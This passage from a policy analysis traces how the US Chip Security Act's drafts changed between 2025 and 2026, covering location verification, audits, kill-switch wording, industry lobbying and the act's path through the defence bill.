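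The draft dropped workload verification and the altering of smuggled chips from the list of subjects to study. It also stated that the Act did not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofencing mechanism (which stops a chip working outside a permitted area) or a hardware-based location check. These changes removed most of what the bill had in common with the January 2024 report. The draft kept location verification, the one mechanism the December 2024 paper described as ready for immediate use.

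The certification option has no close equivalent in the CNAS proposals. It suits a company such as Microsoft, which runs its own data centres abroad and would have a lot to lose by lying. It is less suitable for a chain of resellers, and the draft did not offer it to foreign companies.

A new provision also addressed foreign competition. Commerce could extend American export controls to foreign-made AI chips under a foreign direct product rule, which covers certain goods made abroad with American technology. If that failed to deal with the competition, Commerce could waive the Act's requirements. Otherwise, Nvidia would have had to sell chips with location checks while competing against rivals whose chips had none.

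### The attempt to use the 2025 defence bill

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025) is a version drafted for that year's NDAA. The draft, dated 29 August, kept the one-year deadline, the list of methods and the wording on kill switches.

The text was visibly unfinished. The drafters left two question marks in place of a date. Next to the provision on keeping a record of exported chips, someone asked in brackets what record the bill required. The text also gave Commerce two years to assess stronger mechanisms but only one year to report the results, a mistake already present in the July draft.

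The Chip Security Act did not become law in 2025. The Senate passed the NDAA by 77 votes to 20 on 17 December, and President Trump signed it the next day, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *ICYMI* (2025). Tim Scott, who chairs the committee, highlighted three of the committee's measures in the law, including one on American investment in China, but the Chip Security Act was not among them.

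The GAIN AI Act, a better-known chip measure, also failed that year. It would have made American chip companies serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China. MeriTalk reported that negotiators left it out of the final agreement. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia had lobbied against it with White House support. That opposition may help explain why a bill on chip tracking also failed to advance, but the reported lobbying was about GAIN, which threatened Nvidia's sales more directly.

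### The committee vote of March 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 in March 2026. The advocacy group FDD Action had endorsed the bill on 25 March in *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026), arguing that China had repeatedly obtained advanced American chips by smuggling and used them for its companies' AI models.

The 2025 drafts had required location verification. The committee's new text instead required a mechanism that could reliably show whether someone had illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern", and only "to the maximum extent practicable". An audit can meet that standard without any change to the chip or its software. This flexibility probably made the bill easier for all 42 members to support.

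*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) points out that the committee text calls for "periodic" audits, which need not be random or at short notice. An owner who knows the date can move incriminating equipment before the audit. Rehman has no legal training and describes the post as a quick reading of the bill, but the criticism is sound. Fist and Grunewald had made random selection and short notice central to their inspection scheme for the same reason.

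The Malaysian case illustrates the risk. An audit during the weeks when the servers were in the rented data centre would have found nothing wrong. The next audit would have found empty racks, but by then the chips could have been in China for months. The bill allows Commerce to make audits random but does not require it, so a good regulation could address this weakness.

### The June 2026 amendment

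Huizenga (2026) offered another version for the new defence bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, dated 28 June. This version gives Commerce a more detailed timetable.

Commerce would begin an assessment on the day the law took effect and report to Congress within 210 days on the mechanisms it planned to require. It would propose a rule within 270 days and issue a final rule within a year. If Trump signed such a law on 20 December 2026, Commerce would owe the report in mid-July 2027, the proposed rule in mid-September and the final rule by 20 December, three years after CNAS said the government could adopt location verification immediately.

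The timetable is still tight. BIS would have 60 days after the report to propose a rule, and another 95 days to consult the public and finalize it. The amendment calls for "robust" consultation with companies, security experts and universities at several stages.

Commerce also gets more control over how much the Act requires. Under the amendment, the duty applies "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" in Commerce's own report, instead of "to the maximum extent practicable", so the department could limit the duty by recommending little. Commerce may set different requirements for different regions and companies, so it could demand pings from a new Malaysian cloud company and accept written attestations from Microsoft. That would fit the position in the January 2024 report that the protection a chip needs depends on who holds it.

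The attestation option is broader than the certification in the 2025 drafts. Commerce can accept an attestation from a foreign company it judges reliable. The attesting company must control the chips' repair and disposal as well as their operation, which removes an easy excuse for missing chips.

The June amendment weakened reporting in one respect. The 2025 drafts required companies with an export licence to tell BIS about credible signs of diversion. Under the amendment, Commerce's final rule "may" require a report when a check fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be. That falls short of Grunewald and Fist's proposal, under which Nvidia would have informed BIS. If Commerce left the requirement out, a company could carry out every check and not report a worrying result, unless another rule required it to.

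The June amendment strengthened the registry. The 2025 drafts let Commerce demand information only from companies that had received a licence or other authorization, but the amendment lets it do so from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, distributing or guarding an exported chip. Commerce could use this power to follow a chip through several resellers, which was the main purpose of the registry Fist and Grunewald had proposed. It could also verify a chip's owner and location "in a manner the Secretary determines appropriate", wording that seems broad enough to include random inspections.

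Chips inside the United States are exempt, though, so the Act would not have covered Lenovo's sale to Hsu. The requirement would apply once someone exported such chips, but a smuggler is very unlikely to ask Nvidia to install a location check first. Chips already abroad when the rule took effect would also need no new mechanism until someone re-exported or transferred them.

The conditions for a waiver also changed. Commerce would no longer have to try a foreign direct product rule first. But it would have to find that the mechanisms unduly burdened American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and that its other powers had not dealt with foreign competition. It would then have to give Congress 30 days' notice, up from seven, and supply detailed figures.

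### What the wording on kill switches does

Supporters of the Act can fairly say that it doesn't require a kill switch, but it is less accurate to say that it bans one. Since July 2025, the wording has been a rule of construction, meaning a rule for how courts and officials should read the Act. It provides that nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The June 2026 version adds that the Act does not limit Commerce's powers under other laws.

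The Act would not require a kill switch, but it would not stop Nvidia from building one, and would not clearly stop Commerce from requiring one under some other power. This is still a clear move away from the May 2025 text, which directed Commerce to study ways of changing how smuggled chips work. The Act's requirements also do not include the expiring licences that CNAS proposed in January 2024.

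The June 2026 text also clarified the limit on hardware requirements. Under the 2025 drafts, the Act did not require a "hardware-based" location check. A ping that uses the secret key inside a chip might count as hardware-based, even if the chip needs only new firmware to answer it. The 2026 text excludes only checks that require physical changes to hardware, so Commerce can require a firmware update that uses keys already in the chip.

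### The industry's objections

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chip industry's trade group, called the mandate "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Its concern about testing is reasonable. Researchers had demonstrated timed pings on H100s, but a demonstration with cooperative owners is easier than daily checks in many countries where some owners are trying to cheat. Network congestion can also make an honest customer's chip look suspicious, and violating the Act would count as violating US export control law.

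The objection would have been strongest against the first bill, which gave Commerce 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip. By March 2026 the deadline was a year, and Commerce could choose audits. Audits were neither new nor untested, since Nvidia had carried one out at Megaspeed in 2025. Every version also limited Commerce to techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" when the law took effect, although Commerce and Nvidia might disagree about what was feasible.

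The June 2026 amendment addressed some of the remaining concerns. A company would have reasonable time to verify or repair a failed mechanism before it had to report the failure, if Commerce required reports at all. The trade group's members would also be able to comment on the proposed rule. But the amendment lengthened the Act's deadlines and weakened its guarantees. Rehman suspects that pressure from the Semiconductor Industry Association led to the longer deadlines, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

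Cybersecurity was another concern. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* notes that companies sell the same chips in the United States and allied countries. A hacker who found a flaw in the mechanism might learn the location of chips in military systems or critical infrastructure, or disable them. The article cites the Senate bill's instruction to study ways of modifying illegally acquired chips.

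The House rewrites removed the instruction about disabling chips, which addressed that concern fairly well. The exemption for chips inside the United States helps less than it appears to, because Nvidia might find it simpler to put the same firmware on every chip of a given model. But location checks create much less exposure than an off-switch would, and audits add nothing to the chip.

Foster has given a different account of the industry's private views. On 12 November 2026 Newsroom America summarized an MIT Technology Review report that Nvidia had privately told him the bill's tracking requirements were technically doable. Foster sponsors the bill, so he has an interest in that being true. But less than three weeks later Nvidia announced that it would require certain cloud companies abroad to use location-reporting software, which it could hardly do if tracking were infeasible.

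Nvidia could have thought tracking was feasible and opposed a law requiring it without contradicting itself. A legal requirement would expose the company to penalties and outside scrutiny, and foreign customers may distrust chips tracked under US law. Those are better reasons for opposing the bill than infeasibility, but they are harder to defend before a committee worried about smuggling.

### The 2026 defence bill

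In July 2026 senior senators put the Chip Security Act into the manager's amendment to the Senate version of the NDAA. A manager's amendment is a package of changes that a bill's leaders assemble. *Tech* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026), a press report on the senator's website, named two other chip bills in the package and said that the tech industry strongly opposed all three. Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren had led the effort to include them. The White House had not publicly taken a position.

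The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already advanced versions of all three bills.

Rocco welcomed the package for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that Beijing had denounced it as a threat to global supply chains. The Senate's schedule was a more immediate obstacle, as Democrats had just voted against opening debate on the defence bill because of the Iran war and the bill's cost.

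The chip companies kept lobbying. Mills (2026), in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, reported on 30 September that Nvidia and its competitor AMD were asking the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions. The AI Overwatch Act probably mattered most to them because it restricts legal sales, whereas the Chip Security Act would not forbid any sale that was already legal, as long as the chips met its requirements. Faisal puts Nvidia's latest quarterly sales of less-advanced chips in China at $2.4 billion, though the company had stopped selling H200s there and told investors to expect no revenue from China.

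Scott's approval was the last that the negotiators needed. He backed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December, according to a Politico report cited in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Shortly afterward, he opened the hearing at which Jensen Huang admitted that smuggling was taking place. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reported that two days earlier Huang had answered questions from House investigators behind closed doors for more than 11 hours.

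At the hearing, Banks complained that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill the previous year, but now claimed to support it. Warren said that any chip leaving the United States should carry a tag that shows which country it goes to. Her proposal is simpler than the bill, which by June 2026 let companies rely on audits or attestations instead.

By 4 December House and Senate leaders had agreed to include all three measures, but they had not released the final text and neither chamber had voted on it. Faisal, citing Bloomberg, reported that the text could appear within days. He described the Chip Security Act as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that the negotiated text still allows a choice of methods. The waiver, reporting rules and deadlines could still differ from those in the June amendment.

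The package's other provisions only partly match CNAS's recommendations. CNAS researchers had argued in May 2026 that H200 sales to China take chips away from American companies, but the AI Overwatch Act would leave H200 licences to case-by-case review. It would ban the more powerful Blackwell chips for at least 18 months, down from two years in an earlier version. It would also target Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres, the kind of access Egan and Heim had wanted to keep as an alternative to selling chips.

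### Whistleblower rewards and the BIS budget

Senator Mike Rounds introduced his whistleblower bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, in April 2025. Two months later, Grunewald and Fist endorsed rewards for whistleblowers, which their 2023 paper had not recommended. So CNAS was probably following Rounds's proposal, unless its researchers had privately suggested the idea to his office.

Rounds's whistleblower bill was not one of the three chip bills that Scott approved for the 2026 NDAA, and the June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act contains no rewards for whistleblowers. Unless negotiators add Rounds's bill separately, the defence bill will give BIS more information from companies and chips but give a broker's employees no new reason to come forward, even though they can explain where missing chips went when a failed ping can't.

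Fist and Grunewald first asked Congress to increase BIS's budget in 2023, when it was $191 million. They cited the same figure when they asked again in June 2025, so the first request had produced no visible increase, and inflation had reduced what the money could buy.

The NDAA is the wrong law for most of this request because it sets policy and authorizes defence programmes, while BIS gets its operating money through the yearly spending bills for the Commerce Department. Staff shortages were still slowing BIS's work in 2026, despite any funding Congress had added since June 2025.

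The Chip Security Act would add to that work. Under the June text, Commerce would have to write the first report and the rule, then assess stronger mechanisms after two years and annually for the next three. It would also have to compare American chips with foreign ones each year. None of those provisions includes money for BIS, and someone would still have to investigate missing chips.

### Whether CNAS's work shaped the bills

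Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act about five weeks before CNAS published its June 2025 estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips, so that estimate can't have prompted the bill, though the 2023 and 2024 reports could have. The best evidence for their influence is the first version of the bill, which combined early location checks with later study of workload verification and of ways to alter smuggled chips, and provided for a registry. The drafters are unlikely to have arrived at that combination without reading some of this research or talking to people who had.

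That does not single out CNAS, because IAPS and RAND had published similar ideas, and the January 2024 report was a joint project with IAPS. The drafters could have taken all these ideas from a conversation with someone at any of the three organizations. The bills don't cite outside studies, which is normal for legislation.

The June estimate could have influenced one sentence in the July 2025 draft, a new statement that illegal diversion of chips, particularly to China, was a "significant and growing issue". The draft appeared about five weeks after the CNAS paper. But the sentence gives no number, and by then the drafters could also have learned about smuggling from the arrests in Singapore and a year of press investigations.

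The question in the August draft about what record Commerce was supposed to keep is slight evidence the other way. Fist and Grunewald had answered it in some detail in their 2023 registry proposal, so the drafter apparently did not have that proposal in mind. But this is only one person's note, and Huizenga's staff may have known the paper well.

The bill texts make CNAS's influence plausible but do not prove it. Testimony by CNAS staff, a footnote in a committee report or a member's letter citing the estimate would be better evidence of direct use than similar wording, though a member who already supported a bill might cite the estimate only because it was convenient. Emails or drafts showing that a CNAS researcher supplied a particular provision would be much stronger evidence, but congressional offices rarely publish them.

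The timing of the votes suggests that other causes did more than CNAS's research to advance the bill. CNAS had published its main chip security reports and its smuggling estimate at least six months before Congress finished the 2025 defence bill without the Act. The committee voted 42 to 0 in March 2026, the same month federal prosecutors announced the arrest of Supermicro's co-founder. Lawmakers no longer needed an estimate to believe that chips were being smuggled on a large scale, and groups such as FDD Action were asking them directly to pass the bill.

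The autumn revelations about Huang and Megaspeed came too late to explain the committee vote or the Senate package in July, but they are a better explanation for Scott's decision in December. According to Hendrix's transcript, Scott cited "troubling reports" of diverted chips in his opening statement and asked whether American companies could be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight". He had not publicly supported the measures before that day.
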